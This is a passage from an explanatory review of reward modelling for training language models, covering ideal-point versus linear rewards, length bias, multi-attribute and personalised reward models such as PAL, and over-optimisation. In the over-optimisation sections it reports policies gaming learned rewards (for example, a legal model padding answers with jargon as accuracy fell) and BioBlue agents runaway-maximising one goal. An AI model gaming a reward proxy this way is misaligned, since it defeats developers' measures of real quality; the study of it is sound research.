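The evidence is weaker for other attributes. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested vocabulary that training on human feedback had probably made more common. People chose the text with more of these words 52.4% of the time, but only 46.6% of the time when that text contained "nuanced". The pairs with "nuanced" also had a larger difference in how much of the vocabulary each text used. People may like a little of this vocabulary and dislike a lot, or they may just be tired of "nuanced". The experiment can't locate a peak because it compared only two versions of each text.

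Earlier experiments reviewed in *U-Lens* (2026) varied how strongly a language model expresses uncertainty, but such experiments often measure trust or reliance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), for example, varied whether 192 people saw uncertainty marked for a whole response, for steps of its reasoning or for single words. Marking single words made people agree with the AI system more, while marking whole responses or reasoning steps made them less confident in their own answers. The experiment didn't vary the amount of uncertainty or ask people which version they liked.

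In the PRISM data, phrases expressing caution had almost no association with ratings, at 0.05 points per standard deviation. That could mean people don't care about hedging, or that they prefer a moderate amount, since a peak in the middle of the range would also produce a slope near zero. Ratings were 2.14 points lower per standard deviation of language in which the model refused a request or pointed out that it was an AI. This is a separate attribute from caution, since a model can hedge and still answer.

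Detail has the same problem as length, because more detailed answers are usually longer. Participants praised detail more often than brevity, but nobody varied detail while holding length constant. On flattery, Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer responses that agree with them, but that evidence doesn't show how much agreement is too much. The warmth experiment included humour but didn't vary it separately. None of this work measures a turning point in human preference for detail, hedging, flattery or humour alone.

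### Weighted sums of attribute scores

Some reward models score several attributes instead of producing one overall number straight away. The best-known data for this come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer projects. In HelpSteer2, annotators rate each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A linear layer then predicts all five ratings from a language model's features, and the developer combines them into a reward:

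$$R=\sum_k w_k s_k$$

This weighted sum is a vector model with the ratings as its attributes. If the other scores stay the same, one more point on attribute k changes R by w_k, whether the response started at 0 or at 3. R therefore can't peak at a middle value of any one score, however many attributes there are.

A verbosity rating measures how long-winded a response is, not whether its length is right. *AMoPO* (2025) gives instructions for such a scale. The lowest level is "succinct", and the level just below "moderately long" describes a length adequate for a full response, neither wordy nor concise. Many people would like that level best, but a weighted sum of ratings always favours one end of the scale or the other.

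The reward can still peak at an intermediate length if another score does. Here are invented ratings for the three answers about the wine stain, combined with two different weights on verbosity.

| Length in words | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Helpfulness − 0.25 × verbosity | Helpfulness + 0.75 × verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 800 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

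With the negative weight, the 200-word answer wins, but only because the annotators found it the most helpful. If all three were equally helpful, the 50-word answer would win. With the larger positive weight, the 800-word answer wins even though it is less helpful than the 200-word one. To reward moderate verbosity for its own sake, the developer could add a term such as −(verbosity − 2)², which sets an ideal point at a verbosity of 2.

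A weighted sum of attribute scores can also peak at an intermediate length when none of the individual scores does. Suppose completeness is ln ℓ, where ℓ is the length in hundreds of words, because each extra sentence adds less than the one before, and brevity is −ℓ. With a weight of 2 on completeness and 1 on brevity, the reward is 2 ln ℓ − ℓ. This is highest at 200 words, even though completeness always rises with length and brevity always falls.

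Wang and colleagues compared these approaches on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. A model that predicted all five ratings scored 92.4%, and one that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0%. This suggests that helpfulness ratings include much of annotators' views on length and complexity, though the difference is small. RewardBench doesn't vary one attribute in steps, so neither score shows whether the models learned turning points.

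They also collected direct comparisons of the same responses. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5%. Weighting the loss by preference strength, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better", raised this to 92.7%. Starting this version from the helpfulness model raised the score to 93.7%, and a further adjustment raised it to 94.1%. Ratings and comparisons therefore seem to contain somewhat different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, possibly because of attributes such as length that a five-point rating captures only roughly.

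### Weights that depend on the prompt

A *gated* sum lets the weights vary with the prompt. In ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model, a small network takes the prompt as input and outputs non-negative weights that add up to one. It could give safety more weight for a medical question and coherence more weight for an essay. ArmoRM also subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from the other scores to make them less correlated with length.

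The PRISM data give some support for varying the weights, since length mattered more when the prompt was long and in conversations about controversial topics. But a gate that depends only on the prompt can't create an ideal level, because fixing the prompt fixes the weights, and the sum is then monotone in each score. If the gate could produce negative weights, it might penalise verbosity in advice about the wine stain and reward it in an essay on dyes. The reward would then favour the shortest possible advice and the longest possible essay, other things being equal.

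A gate that also takes the response as input can make an attribute's contribution rise and then fall. Suppose verbosity is s, and its weight is 4 − s. Its contribution is then s(4 − s), which is 0 at both ends of the scale and highest at 2. This is an ideal-point model written as a weighted sum, and it has a peak because the weight depends on the attribute it multiplies. The developer would still need comparisons on both sides of the peak to train such a gate.

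### Training comparisons and attributes together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attach two linear heads to the same network. One head produces a single score and learns from pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The other predicts attribute ratings from HelpSteer2. The training loss adds the Bradley-Terry loss to the squared error of the predicted ratings. To score a response, a developer can use the single score, the mean of the attribute scores, or the average of the two.

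Training the two reward models jointly is meant to make the reward harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues tested this on prompts unlike the training data, using a small language model as the policy and a larger reward model as a substitute for human judgment. The joint model outperformed its competitors. Training the two reward models separately and averaging their outputs was less reliable, and in one test did worse than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model because the attribute model was weak. They also report that a joint model with 7 billion parameters outperformed a baseline with 70 billion.

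The Bradley-Terry head did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem that r_m ≥ c·r_s − ε, where r_s is the head's single score, r_m is the mean attribute score, and c and ε are constants. One of its assumptions is that the attribute scores tend to rise with the single score. Under the theorem, a response with a high single score has a mean attribute score above some minimum, but it could still have too much of one attribute.

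Zhang and colleagues argue that scoring several attributes forces a policy to balance them, so it can't become more helpful without regard to verbosity. An unweighted mean of the scores doesn't force that balance. Unless the developer reverses the verbosity scale, two more points of verbosity make up for two fewer points of helpfulness. The Bradley-Terry head is more flexible because it can use any curved feature in the shared network. But the network mostly learns from the verbosity ratings how wordy a response is, and it still has to learn from the comparisons when a response is too wordy.

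### Letting annotators say that two responses are incomparable

Somebody may also hesitate between two responses because each is better in a different way. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the annotator prefer A, prefer B, call them equally good or call them incomparable. Their model gives each option a vector of utilities, one for each objective, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. Let δ_k be A's advantage on objective k, and δ̄ the average advantage. Each of the four answers gets a score:

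$$h_{A}=\tfrac12\sum_k\delta_k,\qquad h_{B}=-\tfrac12\sum_k\delta_k,\qquad h_{\text{equal}}=\alpha,\qquad h_{\text{incomparable}}=\gamma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k(\delta_k-\bar\delta)^2}+\beta$$

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The parameters α and β set how readily the annotator calls two options equal or incomparable, and γ sets the weight given to conflict between objectives.

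Suppose α and γ are 1 and β is 0. If A is 3 units better on both speed and safety, the annotator prefers A 84% of the time. If A is 3 units better on speed and 3 units worse on safety, the total advantage is zero, and the annotator calls the two options incomparable 94% of the time. A standard Bradley-Terry model would treat this as an even choice and would not capture that both differences were large.

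If the annotator does choose A or B, however, the log-odds are the sum of the δ_k. The model then reduces to Bradley-Terry with a single score, the total utility, which rises with every objective. This score can be highest at a middling length only if one of the utilities peaks there or if several trade off against each other, as completeness and brevity did above.

The choice of objectives also affects which answers count as incomparable. Suppose a person who wants a 200-word answer is judging one of 50 words and one of 350. If the only objective is closeness to the ideal length, the two are equally good. If the objectives are completeness and brevity, each answer is better on one of them, and the model may predict that the person calls them incomparable. Drago and colleagues assume that the developer knows the number of objectives in advance.

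Their results are mainly theorems. They prove that with two or more objectives, a model that behaves sensibly for extreme differences cannot have a loss that is convex in those differences, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss is convex. Training may therefore settle on a suboptimal solution, even with plenty of data.

### Rubrics and judges that write their reasons

A rubric can specify an ideal range directly. Suppose a developer awards one point for mentioning cold water, one for warning against hot water and one for using between 150 and 300 words. The total rises with every criterion the answer meets, but it is highest at intermediate lengths because the last criterion has both a minimum and a maximum. The developer could set a different range for each prompt. However, every length inside the range would earn the same reward, and an answer of 301 words would lose the same point as one of 800.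 A rubric that only lists facts to include sets no upper limit on length and will tend to favour longer answers.

The wording of a judge's question can also suggest an ideal that its scale doesn't measure. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a prompt in which a language model must consider whether a response uses too many words, too few, or about the right number, and then return a whole number from 0 to 4. Another scale in the paper gives 4 to very concise responses and 2 to moderately verbose ones. If a developer used that score as a reward, the shortest answers would win even if the model thought they were too short. To reward the right length, the score would have to measure how well the length suits the question.

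Like distributional preference learning, the method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a distribution for each response, in this case over a fixed set of ratings. Training shifts the chosen response's distribution towards higher ratings. A distribution can have two peaks, for example when half the annotators think a response is excellent and half think it is poor. But the scale measures quality, so a middle rating means a mediocre response, not a moderate amount of some attribute. Like a Bradley-Terry model, the model can learn that a 200-word response deserves the highest rating only if it is trained on suitable comparisons.

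Song and colleagues train a reward model that writes a critique of a response and then scores it. The critique and score can vary each time, so they sample several for both the chosen and the rejected response and average the Bradley-Terry probability over all pairs of chosen and rejected scores. If the chosen response gets scores of 7 and 5 and the rejected one 6 and 4, the estimated probability that the chosen response is preferred is 0.67. On three benchmarks, this model was 2.8% better on average than earlier models that write a critique and score one response at a time.

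A model like this can write that an answer is too long and lower its score, so it can represent a turning point without a separate feature for length. It may also have learned from ordinary text that people dislike rambling, which could help when the comparisons contain no overlong answers. However, the written reason may not determine the score.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* examined generative models that compare two responses, and found that 20 to 30% of their correct verdicts typically came with a flawed critique. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for one 7-billion-parameter model. With only two possible verdicts, a model can often pick the correct one for the wrong reason. Rewarding critiques that made the same main points as human critiques made the verdicts more accurate. Annotators' comments, such as "this is too long", therefore contain information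 that a simple choice leaves out, and developers can use them to train the judge's reasons as well as its scores.

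## Training a policy past the turning point

A reward model that misses a turning point can still predict almost every choice annotators make. The error becomes serious when a developer trains a policy on the reward, because the policy starts to write responses unlike the ones the annotators compared.

### Linear and quadratic rewards

Suppose that the lengths of an untrained policy's answers, in hundreds of words, follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². As described earlier, training multiplies the probability of each length x by exp(r(x)/β). If the reward is linear, r(x) = bx, the logarithm of the new probability is, up to a constant,

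$$-\frac{(x-m)^2}{2s^2}+\frac{bx}{\beta}$$

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of m + bs²/β. This mean grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero.

If the reward is −c(x − a)², which peaks at an ideal length a, the new distribution is also normal, but it is narrower and its mean is

$$\frac{\beta m+2cs^2a}{\beta+2cs^2}$$

This is a weighted average of m and a, so as β shrinks, the mean moves towards the ideal and stops there.

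Let m = 2, s = 1 and a = 4, so that the policy starts at 200 words on average and people want 400. Let their true utility be −0.25(x − 4)², which averages −1.25 before training. The straight line that best fits this curve over the untrained policy's answers has a slope of b = 1. The table shows what happens when a developer trains the policy on that line or on the true curve.

| β | Mean length, linear reward | True utility, linear reward | Mean length, quadratic reward | True utility, quadratic reward |
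|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.50 | 2.67 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −0.25 | 3 | −0.38 |
| 0.25 | 6 | −1.25 | 3.33 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 12 | −16.25 | 3.67 | −0.07 |

With β at 0.5, the linear reward happens to bring the average answer to the ideal length. At 0.25, all the benefit of training is gone, and at 0.1 the average answer has 1,200 words. In the first two rows, the linear reward gives better answers than the correct reward because it pushes harder against the penalty. A developer who tried only those settings could reasonably conclude that the linear reward was better.

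The usual accuracy tests would not reveal the problem either. If the developer draws two answers from the untrained policy, the line and the true curve rank them in the same order 99.8% of the time. The rankings differ only when the two lengths average more than 400 words. After training with β at 0.1, they differ for practically every pair.

The shift is proportional to s², so training moves an attribute farther if it already varies a lot in the untrained policy's answers. With s = 2, the linear reward would reach 1,000 words instead of 400 at β = 0.5. When there are several attributes, their covariance matrix replaces s², so rewarding one attribute can also shift others correlated with it. If the policy's more detailed answers tend to be longer, a reward for detail alone will make its answers longer.

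### The original over-optimisation experiments

*Over-optimisation* happens when a developer keeps training a policy on a learned reward after true quality has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

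They did this in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks one. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$d(k_1-k_2 d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d(k_1-k_2\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

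where k₁ and k₂ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller k₂, so the decline was gentler. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The linear reward above produces a curve of the same form. The KL divergence is half the squared shift in mean length (with s = 1), and the gain in true utility is d(1.41 − 0.5d), which peaks at d = 1.41, where the mean length is 400 words. The resemblance is only weak evidence that the two curves have the same cause, because almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its peak. The curve from the linear reward also matches the formula for best-of-n, although the calculation describes a policy trained with a KL penalty.

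Gao and colleagues' finding about the KL penalty fits the calculation better. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. In the linear case too, β only determines how far the policy moves along a fixed path. They warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Successors up to 2026

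Researchers have since found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. It found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods well. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reports that with these methods, quality can start to fall before the policy finishes its first pass through the training data.

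Training with rubrics doesn't prevent this decline. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics reached a peak gold score of 31.2% on a separate set of hard medical questions at about step 240. The gold score then fell while the proxy score rose to 72%, and by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

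*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more abrupt failure in a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The policy had barely moved, with a KL divergence of 0.007. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously gotten wrong. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

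### Other causes of a falling curve

The horizontal axis of these curves is the amount of training, not the amount of an attribute, so the rise and fall in quality is not evidence of ideal points. Accuracy on legal questions fell even though higher accuracy is never worse.

Gao and colleagues discuss several ways a proxy can fail. If it equals true quality plus independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise. When quality and noise are both normal and equally variable, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of quality on average. Quality never falls, so noise of this kind can't explain the decline. They think the main cause is that training takes the policy outside the range where the proxy was accurate. Their example is a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were always better, so it learned to favor length. They mention seeing very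 long answers in other experiments, even when people would have preferred short ones.

A proxy may also reward length only because informative answers tend to be long. The policy can then add words without adding information, and quality stays level if people don't mind the padding. The curve alone doesn't show which attribute went wrong in any of these cases.

Training can also go wrong by favoring a single bad response, even if no attribute passes a turning point. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, where the least acceptable one has a probability of 2% but gets the highest reward. If its reward were 0.1 higher than that of the other two, training with β at 0.01 would raise its probability from 2% to 99.8%.

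True quality doesn't have to follow this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which adds the same constant to every response's score gets every score wrong but ranks the responses perfectly, so selecting the highest-scoring response does no harm. It cites work by Khalaf and others in which quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. To attribute a drop in quality to a missed turning point, a researcher would have to show that some attribute had passed the level people like, and that moving it back recovered the lost quality.

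### Language-model agents with a target to hold

Some tasks state the ideal level explicitly. *Homeostasis* means keeping a quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, can do this in 10 trials of 100 steps.

At each step, the model receives the current level of some internal quantity and chooses how much to consume, which raises the level. Random changes also push the level up or down. If the level is too high, the model can only wait. After each action, the prompt includes a reward, which falls when the level is too far above or below the target.

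Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two independent targets, both sometimes kept raising one quantity far beyond its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini stayed close to both targets of 100 for the first few steps. It then increased its consumption for the second target in increments of five (15, 20, 25, 30) and finished 10,978 units above that target. In another trial, it did well for about 40 steps but ended 227 units too high.

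Other tasks have no target but give diminishing returns, so the best strategy is to divide effort between two goals. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its 10 units per step fairly evenly at first, then gave everything to the first goal from step 11 onwards. The first goal's total reached 1,076 while the second's stayed at 154. A hint that balance works better improved the results, but GPT-4o mini still abandoned one goal by the sixth step of one trial. In a harvesting task, where taking too much slows regrowth, GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much.

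Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates. They publish the logs and a selection of failed trials, and say that they want to classify failures rather than rank models. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online account of the same work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that averages would hide the pattern, because each failure starts at a different step and may involve either goal. That is a good reason to look at individual trials, but they could still have counted the failed ones. They report that some trials succeeded to the end, and that models usually did not recover once they started to fail.

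The experiment doesn't show that a linear reward caused the failures, although they look like the effect of one. The researchers did not train the models on these tasks, and they list several other explanations. One is that a model imitates its own recent actions. The regular steps of five seem to fit this explanation better than a drive to maximise, since a maximising model could have asked for a thousand units at once. The size of the final excess also partly reflects the task, because a model that has overshot by hundreds of units can't quickly correct it.

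*From homeostasis to resource sharing* describes eight related grid-based test environments that Pihlakas built earlier. They cover some of the same problems, including an agent that maximises a quantity it should keep near a target. They also cover situations where several agents must share resources.

### Penalties on length and distance

The simplest remedy for overlong answers is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each word. In the example, a penalty of 0.8 per 100 words reduces the slope of the linear reward from 1 to 0.2. With β at 0.1, the average length is then 400 words instead of 1,200. Lowering β to 0.05 raises it to 600 words, because the reward is still linear and has no peak. A penalty that starts only above 400 words, and is steeper than the reward, creates a peak, but the developer then has to know the right threshold for each kind of question.

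The evidence for length penalties is mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. A policy that can no longer exploit length may still exploit other features. In the same experiments, smaller models and models kept closer to their starting point relied more on simple features such as length.

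A stronger KL penalty limits every attribute at once. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the policy's win rate. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works like early stopping, since a policy that has gone too far benefits from stopping sooner. But one value of β rarely suits every attribute. Suppose formality also starts at 2, with the same spread and slope as length, but people want a level of 3. The linear reward then produces the preferred formality at β = 1 and the preferred length at β = 0.5.

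### Bounded and saturating rewards

A reward can also level off instead of falling. Suppose the reward equals length up to 400 words and stays constant after that. With β at 0.1, the average answer has about 426 words, and however small β becomes, the average never exceeds about 437. All answers above 400 words earn the same reward, so their probabilities relative to one another stay as they were in the untrained policy, which rarely wrote such long answers.

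This works only if the ceiling is in the right place. If it were at 800 words, the average at β = 0.1 would be about 793 words. A saturating reward also relies on the untrained policy to discourage overly long answers. If that policy often wrote 800-word answers, the flat part of the reward would not discourage them.

Developers usually cap the whole reward rather than the contribution of one attribute. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* found that a lower ceiling on the reward had a similar effect to a stronger KL penalty. It also compared several S-shaped functions for compressing the reward, and the best ones rose quickly at the start of training and then levelled off gradually. To get this shape, the researchers centred the reward so that the starting policy's responses scored near zero, where the function is steepest. A function that started slowly and levelled off abruptly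 gave lower win rates early on and led to reward hacking later.

These results support limiting how much reward a policy can gain, but they don't show that the shaped reward peaks at the right amount of any attribute. A bounded function that always increases preserves the reward model's ranking of responses. If the reward model scores an 800-word response above a 400-word one, the shaped reward is still higher for the longer response, though by a smaller margin.

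### Concave combinations

A *concave* reward increases less with each additional unit of an attribute, so it favours balance when several attributes compete for a limited resource. For example, if 10 units are divided between two goals, the sum of the amounts is always 10, but the sum of their logarithms is highest when each goal gets five. Pihlakas and Kuriakose use the more extreme example of left and right shoes, where a second left shoe is worth almost nothing without a second right one.

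One suggestion is that language models neglect one goal because developers train them on weighted sums, and that concave rewards would make balancing the best strategy. Anthropic's 2022 work, cited as an example, weighted helpfulness and harmlessness linearly. The suggestion is plausible, but whether training on a concave reward would help is untested. Describing one in the prompt was not enough, since the balancing task already had diminishing returns and its prompt explained them.

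Concavity alone doesn't create a turning point either. The reward 2 ln x has the same slope as the linear reward at 200 words. At β = 0.1, its most likely length is about 560 words, compared with 1,200 for the linear reward, and at β = 0.01 it is about 1,520, compared with 10,200. As β falls, the length grows more slowly than under the linear reward but keeps growing, unless the reward also has a term like brevity in the earlier example or some limit forces a trade-off.

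### Fresh comparisons during training

The linear reward in the example fails because the developer fitted it to answers of around 200 words and then used it on answers far from that length. A linear reward can be enough if the developer collects new comparisons as the policy changes. Suppose the developer fits a new line to the current policy's answers after each round and measures the KL penalty from that policy. With β at 1, the average length goes from 200 words to 300, then 350, then 375, and approaches 400. The slope shrinks each time because annotators see more answers that are too long.

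Each round of training must change the policy only slightly. With β at 0.1, the first round moves the policy to answers of 1,200 words. Annotators then find almost every answer too long, and the new line has a slope of −4, which pushes the policy towards the shortest answers it can write. In this example, the process settles at the ideal length only if β is above 0.25.

In a theoretical analysis of repeated rounds, Gao and colleagues assumed that k₁ and k₂ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Covering a total distance d in k rounds instead of one then adds k₂ d log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The gain comes from reducing the part of the error that grows with distance. New comparisons don't remove the loss from ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and they expected the formula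 to fail when the rounds become very short.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists fresh comparisons and ensembles, which combine several reward models, as ways to improve the proxy. An ensemble could help with a missed turning point if its members extrapolate differently, as the two networks trained only on short answers did. A policy trained on the lower of those two networks' scores would gain little from longer answers. But if every member has learned the same straight line, they will all make the same mistake.

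## Reward models built on ideal points

A policy trained on a quadratic reward moves its answers towards the ideal length and stops there, whereas one trained on a linear reward keeps moving them in the same direction. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a quadratic reward on a language model's features and gives each user a separate ideal. PAL is short for pluralistic alignment, and it is mainly meant to model people who disagree. Because it both scores answers by distance and models people separately, either could account for its results.

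### Prototypes and personal weights

PAL starts from the features that an existing network computes for a prompt and a response. A shared mapping f, usually a two-layer neural network, turns these features into a new list of numbers. Everybody has the same f, which is meant to capture which responses people find similar. Users differ in their ideal points, but only within limits. PAL learns K *prototypes*, p₁ to p_K, and places each user's ideal at a weighted average of them:

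$$a_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,p_k,\qquad w_{uk}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k w_{uk}=1$$

In the version called PAL-A, the reward falls with the squared distance from this ideal:

$$r_u(x,c)=-\lVert f(x,c)-f(a_u)\rVert^2$$

Here x represents the features of the response and c those of the prompt. Suppose f leaves length unchanged and the two prototypes are at 50 and 800 words. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 then has an ideal of 200 words. No user can have an ideal of 1,000 words, because a weighted average of the prototypes stays within their range. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that later versions could keep learning new prototypes. If f is nonlinear, an equal mix of two prototypes may not be halfway between them after the mapping.

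A user's ideal in PAL-A is the same for every prompt, although f could in principle map a 200-word answer about wine stains and an 800-word essay on dyes to the same place. PAL-B makes the dependence on the prompt explicit. Each of its prototypes is a function g_k that turns the prompt into a direction, and the reward is an inner product:

$$r_u(x,c)=f(x)\cdot z_u(c),\qquad z_u(c)=\sum_k w_{uk}\,g_k(c)$$

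The outputs of f and of each g_k have norm 1. (Chen and colleagues write both rewards with the opposite sign, so that lower is better.)

PAL-B scores answers by direction, but for vectors of norm 1 this gives the same ranking as distance, so it can still represent a moderate preference. Suppose f places a 50-word answer at (1, 0), a 200-word answer at (0.71, 0.71) and an 800-word answer at (0, 1), and the prototypes point to (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a user with equal weights, the answers score 0.50, 0.71 and 0.50, so the 200-word answer ranks first. If the prototypes point in exactly opposite directions, equal weights cancel out and all answers get the same score, which represents indifference rather than a moderate preference.

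### Training and placing a new user

The training data must record who made each comparison. At each step, the developer takes a small batch of comparisons from many users, computes each user's ideal point from their current weights, scores both responses and computes a loss from the difference between the scores. The developer then adjusts f, the prototypes and the users' weights together. The loss can be the Bradley-Terry loss or another, such as the hinge loss, which is zero once the chosen response's score is ahead by a fixed margin. Training also changes the original network in the "Large" versions of PAL, but not in the "Tiny" versions.

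To fit the model to a new user, the developer freezes everything except that user's K weights. With two prototypes, there is one number to find, however many features the network has. In the length example, suppose a new user prefers a 300-word answer to a 100-word one, and a 200-word answer to a 600-word one. If neither choice is a mistake, the user's ideal lies between 200 and 400 words, so the weight on the 800-word prototype lies between 0.20 and 0.47. Before a new user has compared any answers, PAL can use the average weights of existing users.

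### How many answers the theory asks for

With a linear f, PAL-A is the ideal-point model with a shared unknown distance that Canal and colleagues analysed, except that the ideals are mixtures of prototypes. Let N be the number of users, m the number of comparisons each makes and D the number of features. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss on new pairs exceeds the best possible loss for such a model by at most the order of

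$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+KD+KN}{Nm}}$$

ignoring logarithms. The D² comes from the distance, KD from the prototypes and KN from the users' weights. Once there are at least D² users, this is about √(K/m), so the number of answers needed per person grows with K. Without prototypes it grows with D, which can be in the thousands.

For people who were not in the training data, the corresponding bound is of order

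$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

The first term falls only if the developer recruits more people, because it measures how well the shared mapping and prototypes carry over to new people. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so D² is about 17 million people. In the main summary experiment below, where N is ten and K is two, even two features push the first term above 1, the largest loss the theorem allows. The second term also requires more data than the experiments seem to need. Ignoring constants, it falls to 0.1 with two prototypes only after about 200 answers per person.

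Both theorems assume a linear mapping and items drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere, and neither covers PAL-B. They support the idea that sharing prototypes reduces the number of answers needed, but they don't explain the accuracy of the neural versions.

### Simulated users with real ideal points

Chen and colleagues first tested PAL-A on simulated users who always choose the item closer to their ideal. In one simulation, 100 users each made 100 comparisons of items described by two coordinates, and every user had one of three ideals. PAL-A correctly predicted 72.2% of new choices with one prototype, 84.0% with two, and 91.3% with three. The single prototype was near the average of the three true ideals, as expected from the algebra of averaged squared distances.

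These users' ideal points have items on every side, so an item can have too much of a coordinate for them. The results show that three prototypes beat one when there are three groups. But Chen and colleagues fitted only PAL-A to these data, so we can't tell from the results how well a model with three preferred directions would have done.

### Summaries labelled by length

The best-known results for PAL come from a collection of Reddit posts with pairs of machine-written summaries, which Li and others had modified to create disagreement. They kept the ten workers who had judged the most pairs, split them into a majority and a minority, and replaced their choices so that the majority always chose the longer summary and the minority always chose the shorter one. This left 20,969 comparisons for training and 4,921 for testing.

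To test PAL on new users, Chen and colleagues took 31 other workers with at least 100 comparisons each. They randomly assigned 70% of these workers to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones. They gave PAL ten comparisons from each worker and had it predict the others. The table gives each model's accuracy. All the PAL models have two prototypes and build on OPT-350M, a small language model. P-DPO, Li and others' personalised version of Direct Preference Optimization, uses a model about 19 times as large.

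| Model | Existing users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| PAL-B, Large | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| PAL-A, Large | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B, Tiny | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| PAL-A, Tiny | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| P-DPO, individual | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |

For existing users, PAL-B is slightly more accurate than P-DPO with a far smaller network. Its 37-point lead for new users is less impressive, because P-DPO gives every new user the same general profile, while PAL learns from ten of each person's choices. The task is also very easy for anyone who knows how the labels were made, since a rule that used one choice from each user and then counted words would get all the other comparisons right.

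Half of the simulated tastes always favor longer summaries and the other half always favor shorter ones, so no simulated user wants a summary of moderate length. A vector model with length as its only attribute and a positive or negative weight for each user describes both kinds of taste exactly. The experiment therefore can't show that ideal points help, however accurate PAL is.

### Summaries judged by the workers themselves

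An earlier preprint, *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), had used the workers' own choices. It tested PAL-A, with a small network on top of frozen sentence features, on a trimmed version of the same collection. Accuracy for existing users was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. For new users, who were given the average ideal point instead of one fitted to their choices, it was 59.2%, 59.5% and 59.2%. The personalised model by Li and others, which used a 6-billion-parameter network, scored 61.7% for existing users and 60.7% for new ones.

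Extra prototypes thus gained at most 0.4 points when the disagreements were real. One explanation is that the workers' preferences differed little, because the researchers who collected the summaries gave them a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough. But the model was also only 59% accurate, so it missed most of what decided people's choices, including whatever they had in common. A model this inaccurate is unlikely to detect subtle differences between readers.

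### Images and the effect of strict rubrics

Pick-a-Pic is a large collection of choices between two computer-generated images for the same text prompt. Chen and colleagues trained PAL-B with 6.3 million adjustable parameters on frozen image features and compared it with PickScore, a reward model of nearly a billion parameters. On 7,804 test pairs that do not overlap with PickScore's training data, PAL-B was right 70.5% of the time and PickScore 68.0%. When both used the same training set, PAL-B scored 70.0%.

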